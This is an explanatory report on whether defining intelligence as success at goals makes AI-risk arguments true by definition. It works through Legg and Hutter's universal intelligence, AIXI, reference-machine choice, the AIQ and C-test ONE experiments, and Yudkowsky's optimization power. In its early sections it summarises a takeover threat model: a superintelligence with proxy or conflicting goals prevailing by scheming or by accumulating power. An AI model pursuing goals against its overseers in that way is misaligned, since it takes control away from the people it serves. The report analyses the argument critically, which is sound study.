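# Does defining intelligence as general optimization power make AI risk claims true by definition?

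## The risk argument and what a tautology is

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more intelligent than any human. None exists yet, though the leading AI companies say they want to build AI that can do anything a person can. Some philosophers and computer scientists have long argued that a superintelligence could be a catastrophe for humanity. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the argument to many readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made it since the early 2000s. In *The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's position, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments act soon and forcefully.

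Proponents of the AI risk argument often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different situations, and then conclude that a superintelligent machine would achieve its goals. Critics object that this conclusion only repeats the definition, so we learn nothing from it about machines that people could actually build. To judge this objection, we need to know how the conclusion fits into the larger argument and what it means for a statement to be true by definition.

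### The argument in four steps

Writers give the argument at very different lengths. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about the future of AI, describes one version as apparently among the most common, and judges it suggestive but not watertight, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or something about as bad). Boiled down, it runs:

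1. Someone may build a superintelligence.
2. Its goals may differ from ours.
3. It would get what it wants.
4. So we may lose control of the future.

This report calls the third step the *success claim*. "Wants" is used here only in the sense that a chess program wants to win. For MIRI, a system is goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about some particular long-term outcome, even if it has no human-like desires or feelings.

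The opening step rests on facts about computers and AI's recent record. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best. The step about goals rests on how developers make these systems. They train an AI rather than writing its goals line by line, and training may leave it pursuing a proxy for the goals they intended. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured whatever spread an organism's genes and produced, among other things, people with a taste for junk food. Any of these claims could be wrong, or right but irrelevant to future systems.

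A difference in goals is not enough to make AI a risk. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, and would conflict only if there were too little energy for both projects. The argument's step about goals therefore has to mean a difference that leads to serious conflict. Grace words the step much more strongly, as the claim that the outcomes such systems want would probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe.

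The success claim connects a machine with bad goals to a bad future. Without it, the machine might be only a nuisance. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) makes the same point in *Friendly AI*. He says that as long as our machines are relatively dumb, humans will achieve their goals in the end, and the only question is how much trouble the machines will cause along the way.

Longer versions of the argument give reasons for the success claim. Grace gives two, and the argument needs at least one of them. The first is that superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, either through exceptional skill at designing technology and scheming or through a cycle of self-improvement. The second is that it might gradually come to control the future by accumulating power and resources, which its greater intelligence makes easier to get. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), which reconstructs the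 argument of Bostrom's book, has a similar premise that some superintelligent agent would probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a position in which no power on Earth could stop it doing as it pleased. These are all causal claims, so one can ask whether events would really happen that way.

Shorter versions of the argument often give a definition in place of a causal explanation. Tegmark starts by defining intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. He infers that a superintelligent machine would "by definition" be better at achieving its goals than we are at achieving ours, and "will therefore prevail". The passage supposes that someone has unleashed such a machine, but given that supposition, the only support for "prevail" is the meaning of the word "intelligence". In the next paragraph, Tegmark adds empirical support by inviting the reader to download a chess engine and try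 to beat it, which the reader could in principle do.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use a similar definition in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster in a wheel have little in common inside, but we call both engines because they turn other energy into motion. In the same way, anything that predicts the world and steers it toward some outcome counts as intelligent. Another page on the site, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, claims that the smarter such systems are, the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". Together, the two pages raise the suspicion that this claim is true by definition, since if being smart just means being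 good at steering, a smarter system will of course get where it is steering.

The complaint about definitions fits Bostrom's version of the argument far less well than it fits some others. In his 2015 TED talk, transcribed as Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he does call a superintelligence "a really strong optimization process", meaning one that is extremely good at using available means to reach its goal. But he uses this definition to show that a machine could be highly intelligent and still have a goal that no human would find worthwhile. His claim that a superintelligence would succeed comes earlier in the talk, and he bases it on the technologies that such a system might invent. He also hedges that claim, saying the system would be able to get what it wants "at least in some scenarios".

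### True by definition

A *tautology*, in the sense used here, is a statement made true by the meanings of its words, so that no observation could count against it. (Logicians use the term more narrowly, for statements such as "it is raining or it isn't", and philosophers usually call the wider class "analytic".) The textbook example is "bachelors are unmarried". If a researcher reported finding a married bachelor, we would conclude that the researcher had misunderstood the word. *Willard Van Orman Quine*, an introduction to the American philosopher, contrasts this example with "That bachelor is wearing a grey suit", which we have to check by looking. A statement of this sort, which could turn out false and so tells us something about the world, is a *substantive claim*.

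George Bealer (1998), in *Analyticity*, recounts that Quine himself and Morton White argued in the early 1950s that the distinction's terms were fundamentally unclear and that philosophers should give them up. Many prominent philosophers rejected their arguments, though some scepticism has lasted. The worry is most pressing for old words whose meanings nobody ever fixed. It matters less when a writer says what a word will mean and then draws a conclusion from that definition, as Tegmark does.

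Many sentences can be read either as tautologies or as substantive claims. One example is "the best team wins". If "best" means "the one that wins", the sentence is true whatever the result, and useless to anyone placing a bet. If "best" means the team with the most skilful players, as judged by scouts before the match, the sentence is substantive and often false, because skilful teams lose to bad luck or bad weather. A speaker's reaction to an upset shows which meaning they intend. Someone who says "the best team lost today" has a standard for "best" other than winning, which someone who says "then they can't have been the best" lacks.

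Whether an objection to a definition is fair depends on the kind of definition. A *stipulative definition* assigns a meaning to a word regardless of how people already use it. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) introduces the new word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Under that definition, "raimexes are rational" is certain, and nobody can refute it by appealing to ordinary usage, because the word had none. A descriptive definition has to fit existing usage, so if a philosopher defines knowledge in a way that conflicts with how people speak of knowing things, the conflict is an objection. An intermediate kind, which Rudolf Carnap called explication, keeps some central uses of an existing word and stipulates the rest for a purpose.

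Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence is probably closest to explication. They say it matches how computer scientists typically think about the subject, which is a claim about usage, but they don't object to others defining the word differently elsewhere. *If Anyone Builds It* says, "Words are just words." They also separate the definition from what they call their substantive claims about the world, and offer it to help readers understand those claims. This approach is reasonable. A stipulation can't be false. At worst, it is unhelpful, or readers forget it halfway through and slip back to the ordinary meaning.

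A definition cannot show that anything satisfies it. "Raimexes are rational" would be true even in a universe containing only rock. A perpetual-motion machine never runs down, by definition, but none exist. The most famous attempt to prove existence from a definition is Anselm's eleventh-century argument for God, whose key step, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is a definition. Anselm defined God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. He argued that such a being must exist, because otherwise one could think of something greater, the same being but existing. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same method could prove the existence of a perfect island. Nobody in the AI debate argues quite like Anselm, but defining a superintelligence as a system that gets whatever it wants still leaves open whether such a system is possible, let alone whether one is coming.

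A serious argument can include a tautology. Suppose a visa is open only to married people, and Tom is a bachelor. Then Tom can't have the visa. This reasoning uses the tautology "bachelors are unmarried", but Tom may still learn something from the conclusion. All the information comes from the visa rule and the fact about Tom, and the tautology connects them. Similarly, someone could grant that the success claim is true by definition and still hold that the four-step argument is sound and important, provided that the steps about building a superintelligence and about its goals are substantive and well supported.

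Suppose, with invented numbers, that "superintelligence" first means a machine with mental abilities far beyond ours. There is a 1/2 chance that someone builds one, a 1/2 chance that its goals then conflict badly with ours, and a 1/5 chance that such a machine would get its way. If the three are independent, the chance of disaster is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 1/20. Now change the definition so that a machine counts as a superintelligence only if it would also get its way. Its success becomes certain, but fewer machines qualify, so the chance that someone builds a superintelligence drops from 1/2 to 1/10. The chance of disaster is 1/10 × 1/2 × 1, which is still 1/20. The new definition moves the uncertainty about whether the machine would succeed into the question of whether anyone will build one. The estimate goes wrong only if someone keeps the old 1/2 chance of building the machine while treating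 its success as certain, which gives a risk of 1/4.

### Two senses of intelligence

The example depended on two senses of the word "intelligence", both common in the literature. In the *goal-achieving sense*, intelligence is success in reaching goals, whatever produces that success. In the *cognitive sense*, it is a set of mental abilities, such as learning, reasoning and planning, which one can measure separately from how well the agent does in the world.

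Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much practical success they include. MIRI describes it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. This description already includes a good part of the machine's success. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* quotes Bostrom's phrase about exceeding "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which mentions only performance at thinking. A separate charge is that proponents need both senses of superintelligence at once to make the whole argument work.

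In *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts a conversation that illustrates the difference. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that definition made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power. When he tried a definition closer to skill with abstract concepts, the link to getting one's way became doubtful. "The physicists are not running the world," he observes. Grace has the same doubt about machines. Money, allies and social standing also help an agent get what it wants, and she knows of no reason to think a lead in intelligence would always outweigh a lead in those.

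In the cognitive sense, the success claim is substantive and open to dispute. The goal-achieving sense is harder to judge, because whether the claim is substantive depends on how a definition includes success. Two of the proposed definitions are precise enough to calculate with. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *universal intelligence* averages an agent's rewards over a vast range of situations, and Yudkowsky's *optimization power* measures how unlikely an outcome as good as the one achieved would have been without the agent.

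Whether "the best team will win today" is a tautology depends on what "best" means. If it means the winner of today's match, the sentence is empty. But if it means the team at the top of the league table, the sentence is a forecast that could be wrong, even though "best" is still defined only by wins. Is "a superintelligence would get what it wants" empty in the same way, or is it a forecast? And if it is a forecast, what reason is there to think that any machine will ever be superintelligent?

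## Intelligence as average success across environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence ranks agents by their results across every environment that a computer could simulate. They published it in 2007, a few years before Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and it is probably the best-known attempt to turn "good at achieving goals" into a formula.

### From seventy definitions to one

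Legg and Hutter started from other people's definitions of intelligence, gathering some seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Many name a mental ability. The psychologist Lewis Terman, for instance, called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Others are based on results. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as your skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life. Edwin Boring said that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure.

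Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

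This leaves out the mental abilities that many of the seventy mention. A statement signed by 52 experts describes a general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reply that their definition already covers these abilities, because an agent without them would do worse. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whatever those are. Their definition therefore uses the goal-achieving sense, and they accept that a machine would count as intelligent even if it did well only by looking up every answer in an absurdly large table. They write that an agent with a high score is "by definition, able to successfully operate in a wide range of environments".

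### The formula

Legg and Hutter's formula for the *universal intelligence* of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The Greek letter π (pi) stands for the agent, which is formally a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The formula does not depend on how the rule works inside, so π could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons. Money and allies are not part of the rule, but that does not settle whether they can affect the score.

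μ (mu) stands for an environment, which is also a rule. It takes the history so far and returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The rewards specify the goal. To test an agent at chess, you write an environment that follows the rules of chess and rewards winning. The only restrictions are that a computer could in principle compute the environment's probabilities, and that the rewards never total more than 1, however long the interaction lasts.

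V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and it lies between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. The total stays within bounds if the reward for a correct guess is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so an agent that always guesses one head has a V of 0.5 and an agent that always guesses two has a V of 0.25. If the coins are biased, a different guess may be best, and an agent can learn this by keeping count of the results.

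K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because a program that prints them almost always has to contain them. K measures how complicated an environment is, not how hard it is to do well there. For example, an intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does has a high K but is easy.

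The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight based on its complexity. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. We multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight, and the Σ (sigma) means we add up the results.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. (Real programs would be longer.) Two agents, A and B, earn the rewards shown here.

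| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.1125 |
| Total | | | | | 0.675 | 0.5625 |

A is the more intelligent agent, scoring 0.675 to B's 0.5625. But B does far better in the third environment, so the totals alone don't show which of the two would prevail in a particular environment.

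Legg and Hutter apply the formula to some familiar cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it is superb in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and useless in the rest. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, since nearly every environment has some regularity to exploit. Legg and Hutter are unsure about humans. Much of the brain is specialised for our own senses, and they wonder whether we would score so well compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

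AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already devised, has the highest possible score on this scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, that AIXI earns the highest reward on average but not in every individual environment.

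### Why environments can't all count equally

A ranks above B only because of how the environments are weighted. If the three environments counted equally, B would rank higher, with an average of 0.7 against A's 0.63. But a measure that covers all computable environments can't give them equal positive weights, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity.

Even with a finite number of environments, equal weights can give every agent the same average score. Suppose each environment is a sequence of three binary digits, and the agent sees the first two and is rewarded for correctly predicting the third. There are eight such sequences, from 000 to 111. For any first two digits, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1, so every prediction rule, whether it always repeats the second digit or never does, is right in exactly four of the eight environments.

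This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains, they show that all search algorithms meeting certain conditions perform equally well on average over all problems. The proofs need a very strong assumption that the problems have little structure, such as a uniform distribution, in which every possibility is equally likely. If the simple sequences 000 and 111 count double in the example, the two rules no longer tie, because "repeat the last digit" scores 6 out of 10 and its opposite scores 4.

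Some critics have argued that the theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems don't apply, because their formula doesn't weight environments equally. They are right, but an agent's score then depends heavily on the choice of weights. They justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

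Legg and Hutter accept that reasoning well can lead to disaster. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or no?" Whoever answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player will be saying yes, but on the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. On their account, intelligence is a matter of taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, and the weights are supposed to ensure that such actions do succeed on average.

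*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), by contrast, argues that equal weights are absurd. If the sky has been blue for a thousand years, a uniform assumption about its colour over time makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. This is a good argument against uniform weights but a much weaker one for 2^(−K) in particular, since many other ways of favouring regular worlds would also predict a blue sky.

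### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, so K is defined relative to a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing a reference machine is much like choosing a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment.

The choice of machine often hardly matters. If a 100-bit program lets one machine imitate another, switching between them adds at most 100 bits to the complexity of anything, which is trivial for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. In universal intelligence, though, the complexity K is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

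In the three-environment example, a much smaller change reverses the ranking. Suppose that on another machine the third environment takes 1 bit to describe and the first takes 3. A's score falls to 0.4125 and B's rises to 0.675, though neither agent behaves differently in any environment.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Their example starts with an AIXI built for one reference machine and an environment where its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. There is a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. Under that weighting, the AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

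Leike and Hutter also show that a useless agent can get a high score. In another of their environments, everything proceeds normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but the first departure from it brings zero reward forever. If that policy is to do nothing and the environment has enough weight, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is entirely subjective.

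Ruling out these machines as perverse requires a way to say which machines are simple or natural, and that is hard to do without already having a machine in mind. Legg and Hutter also relied on simplicity in 2007, when they acknowledged that rankings could change with the machine but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Their own figures suggest that the test is also too lenient, since a rigged machine that leaves the ordinary environments about a thousandth of the weight needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the standard one.

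*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers another reply. It argues that the choice of machine matters only when there is little data, and that an agent given all of science as background knowledge would make nearly the same predictions on any machine. This is a good answer for prediction, because a forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she forecast today. But an agent that chooses its actions may never learn what would have followed from the ones it avoids. Leike and Hutter's rigged AIXI never departs from its policy, so it never finds out that the threatened punishment isn't real.

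Others would settle the matter by picking one machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the physical universe itself, so that a message's complexity would depend on the size of the smallest physical machine able to compute it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", a choice people can converge on because it stands out. Agreeing on a machine would at least stop anyone from rigging the score after seeing the results, but it wouldn't show that the environments the machine weights most heavily are the ones that matter.

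Legg and Veness (2011) make what may be the most useful suggestion for predicting what an AI would do in our world. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they observe that a complex reference machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge came up in the test about as often as in life. A high score on such a machine would be good evidence of practical ability, but the machine would be far harder to build than a simple one, and they didn't try. Genewein and colleagues mention the related option of restricting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

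### From formula to test

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no computer program can compute K in general. We can only be sure that a program is the shortest one that does a job if we rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those keep running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which of them will eventually stop. Finding a short program gives us an upper limit on K, but there may still be a shorter one we haven't found.

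Legg and Hutter don't consider this a flaw in the definition. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, one with no pattern of any kind. No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random, but the definition still specifies what statisticians' tests are meant to detect. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks, which makes the score computable but means the tasks and weights have to be chosen by hand.

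Legg and Veness approximate the original sum without calculating K. They generate environments by writing programs at random, one symbol at a time. Long programs are less likely to come up than short ones, so simple environments appear more often and need no extra weighting. The agent's score is its average reward across these environments, which they call its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

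They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine and added a command for random numbers to it. They cut off any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. Rewards ran from −100 to 100, and they chose at random whether to reverse the sign, so an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

Legg and Veness tested six types of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. The simplest acted at random. The next tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three more used versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions pay off in which situations. The most sophisticated was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order they expected, with the random agent lowest and MC-AIXI highest. MC-AIXI did worse in shorter trials, apparently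 because its complex model of the world took longer to learn. More computation for planning consistently raised its score.

These results didn't follow from the definition of AIQ. MC-AIXI could have come last, and the researchers would then have had to doubt either the agent or the test. The ranking also held under small changes to the reference machine, such as more symbols on its tape or a different order of outputs. This is only weak evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of machine, because Legg and Veness tried only one language and its close variants. That language was the first they tried, which they took as a sign that they had not just been lucky.

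*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) presents C-test ONE, a successor to the C-test that José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced in 1998. In the original test, people or machines continue sequences of letters, and each item is graded by its Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and, unlike K, is computable. The main change in C-test ONE is that the reference machine is now a language model.

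One item begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, the first letters of the symbols of the chemical elements, starting with hydrogen and helium. That pattern would need a long program on a bare machine like BF, but a language model may need only the hint "chemical elements". Hernández-Orallo estimates an item's difficulty by searching for the lowest-scoring hint that gets a small model to continue the sequence correctly. The score depends on how improbable the hint's wording is to the model, given the sequence, plus a term for how long the model takes to work out the answer. He also discards ambiguous items, such as a, b, b, c, c, which might continue with another c if each letter appears once more than the last, or with d if every letter after a appears twice.

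The procedure generated 151 items, of which 51 passed every check with the model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo then gave the test to twelve language models. They failed more often on items with higher estimated difficulty, with a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. Ten of the models also had a score on the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many ordinary benchmarks. For these ten, ability as measured by the test had a correlation of 0.76 with the index. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a test with a sensibly chosen reference machine can rank today's systems much as other tests do.

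The test can also measure difficulty beyond what current systems can manage. Its items go up to 380 bits, and the strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, should solve fewer than a third of those above about 190 bits. A weak model can therefore help set questions for a much stronger one, though such hard items are still few. The results still depend on the choice of machine. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, only 32 items passed, and many were rated harder.

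C-test ONE is better described as related to universal intelligence than as an estimate of it. Its items are all sequences, written in English and reliant on Western culture. The model taking the test never has to explore or deal with the consequences of its actions, which is why Legg and Veness considered the original C-test incomplete. Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as a possible next step.

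## Intelligence as optimization power

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent across every computable environment. Yudkowsky's *optimization power* scores a single outcome by how unlikely a result at least that good would have been if nothing had steered toward it. He set out the idea in two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, and based a definition of intelligence on it.

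His first example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a working vehicle, let alone one as good as a Corolla. The car is highly optimized because its designers had to find one of these rare arrangements, though it isn't optimal, since faster and safer designs are possible.

### From an outcome to a number

Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible outcomes, all equally likely if nobody intervenes. Rank them from the one the system most prefers to the one it least prefers, and say the system achieves the 1,024th best. Counting that one, 1,024 outcomes are at least as good, which is a share of 1 in 1,024. Turn the fraction upside down to get 1,024, and take the base-two logarithm, the number of twos you multiply together to reach it. The answer is 10, so the system exerted 10 bits of optimization power. As a formula:

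optimization power = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Each extra bit halves the size of the target. The 512th best outcome would score 11 bits, and the best would score 20, the maximum here. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable, since the chance of producing a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling letters is far below one in a trillion. They also let us add scores. Two independent 10-bit successes make 20 bits, because the chance of both happening by luck is 1 in 1,024 × 1,024.

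The score measures a single outcome, so a high score can come from luck. Someone picking blindly will land in the top 1,024 about once in every 1,024 tries. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore scores an action by averaging the bits over all the outcomes it might lead to. Even then, a blind pick in this example averages about 1.4 bits rather than zero, because no outcome scores below zero and so bad outcomes can't offset lucky ones.

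Yudkowsky used ranks so that he could compare agents that want different things. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from 2008, he considers measuring intelligence by the average utility an agent achieves, where utilities are numbers for how much it values each outcome. But adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, changes none of its preferences, so comparing two agents' averages is meaningless. Neither change affects how the outcomes rank, so a measure in bits avoids this problem.

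### What the number depends on

The same outcome can get a very different score under different preferences. Reversing the preferences in the example would cut the outcome's score from 10 bits to about 0.001 bits, because nearly every alternative would then be at least as good.

This makes it tempting to choose the preferences after seeing the result. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we decide afterwards that the coin preferred exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's test is whether describing what a system wants, and how powerful it is, shortens the total description of what we observe. The coin fails because stating its supposed preference takes as long as listing the flips. Preferences inferred from earlier behaviour can pass if they help predict what the system does next.

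The score also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If a chess game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, a win is one outcome in three and scores about 1.6 bits. If we count every possible final position instead, the score depends on what fraction of those positions are wins, and nothing in chess determines which way to count. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows for weighting outcomes by their probability without optimization, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses such a baseline even when simple counting is possible. If the baseline chance of winning is 1/8, a win scores 3 bits. Splitting "win" into a thousand equally preferred winning positions doesn't change the score, because their probabilities still add up to 1/8.

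That solves the counting problem but leaves us to choose the baseline. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through ten junctions, each with two roads, and only one route gets you there. Your friend exerts 10 bits compared with a driver who turns at random. The same drive has an infinite score compared with a parked car, which has no chance of arriving, and a score close to zero if a taxi would almost certainly have taken you anyway. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right baseline is basically the entire problem. To choose the probabilities, we already have to know that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

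People often use themselves as the baseline without noticing. They give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress.

### What bits leave out

Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. You don't know which way it is set, and you force it into the "saved" position. If both settings were equally likely, this takes one bit of optimization, the same as setting the switch for a porch light. He was making a point about physics, that forcing the switch into a known state releases a little disorder elsewhere, perhaps as one photon of waste heat. But the example also shows that bits don't measure how much is at stake. A system with very little optimization power could decide the fate of the world if it controlled such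 a switch.

Bits don't measure difficulty in the everyday sense either. Toby, a commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, yet this task is harder for a programmer. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we spot the short program at once. Someone who tried outputs at random and learned only whether each one passed would find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of how small a target is, but on his account they still don't measure how hard a task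 is for any particular mind.

Using ranks alone causes a more serious problem. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default, and an agent values them at 0, 3 and 4. The table compares three actions the agent could take.

| Action | Average value | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 |
| Pick blindly | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Take an even chance of the best or the worst | 2 | 0.79 |

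The more bits an action scores, the less the agent gets of what it values. So even under a definition based only on preferences, more optimization power doesn't always mean more success by the agent's own standards.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to make the measure depend on the values again. It subtracts the worst outcome's value from every value, then calculates what share of the baseline's average value comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of that average and scores 0.81 bits. But adding an outcome worth minus a million to the list raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits, even though the new outcome has no chance of happening. The essay leaves this problem open.

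Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, has since suggested a different approach, which scores an action by the smallest shift in probabilities away from the baseline that would have achieved an equally high average value. On this measure, the guaranteed 3 scores above zero, while the blind pick and the gamble both score zero because neither beats the baseline's average of 2.33. A fuller version distinguishes those two by subtracting the smallest shift that would bring the average back up to the baseline's, which gives the gamble a negative score. The drawback is that we can no longer score each outcome separately and take the average.

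### "Efficient" and "cross-domain"

When Yudkowsky published the measure, the economist Robin Hanson commented that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits of optimization in one domain. His full definition is *efficient cross-domain optimization*, and "efficient" and "cross-domain" each exclude something that scores well on bits alone.

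The "cross-domain" condition rules out Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Without it, a program that excelled at one board game could count as more intelligent than any person. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

The word "efficient" rules out natural selection. It is powerful in many domains, having produced eyes, wings and brains, but it took 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's estimate, some 10^44 experiments. He thinks human engineers with the same time and number of trials would make far better products. A commenter on *Optimization* gave another reason to count resources. If resources are ignored, the best method is usually to check every possibility, and a program that did so in the first example would score the full 20 bits without any cleverness.

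Yudkowsky first proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. When Hanson objected, Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". He gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed, because it needed only twice the computing, while a blind search would need about a trillion times as many tries to reach 80 bits as to reach 40. Yudkowsky suggested that we might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and many pairs of minds have no definite order.

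"Cross-domain" is vaguer still. Yudkowsky gave no list of domains and no rule for combining scores from different ones, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives every environment an exact, if debatable, weight. Toby also pointed out that the no-free-lunch theorems prevent Yudkowsky from simply including every domain. Optimization is the only one of the definition's three parts that has a formula, and Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate it exactly for real-world problems. He offers it as an ideal for practical measures to approximate.

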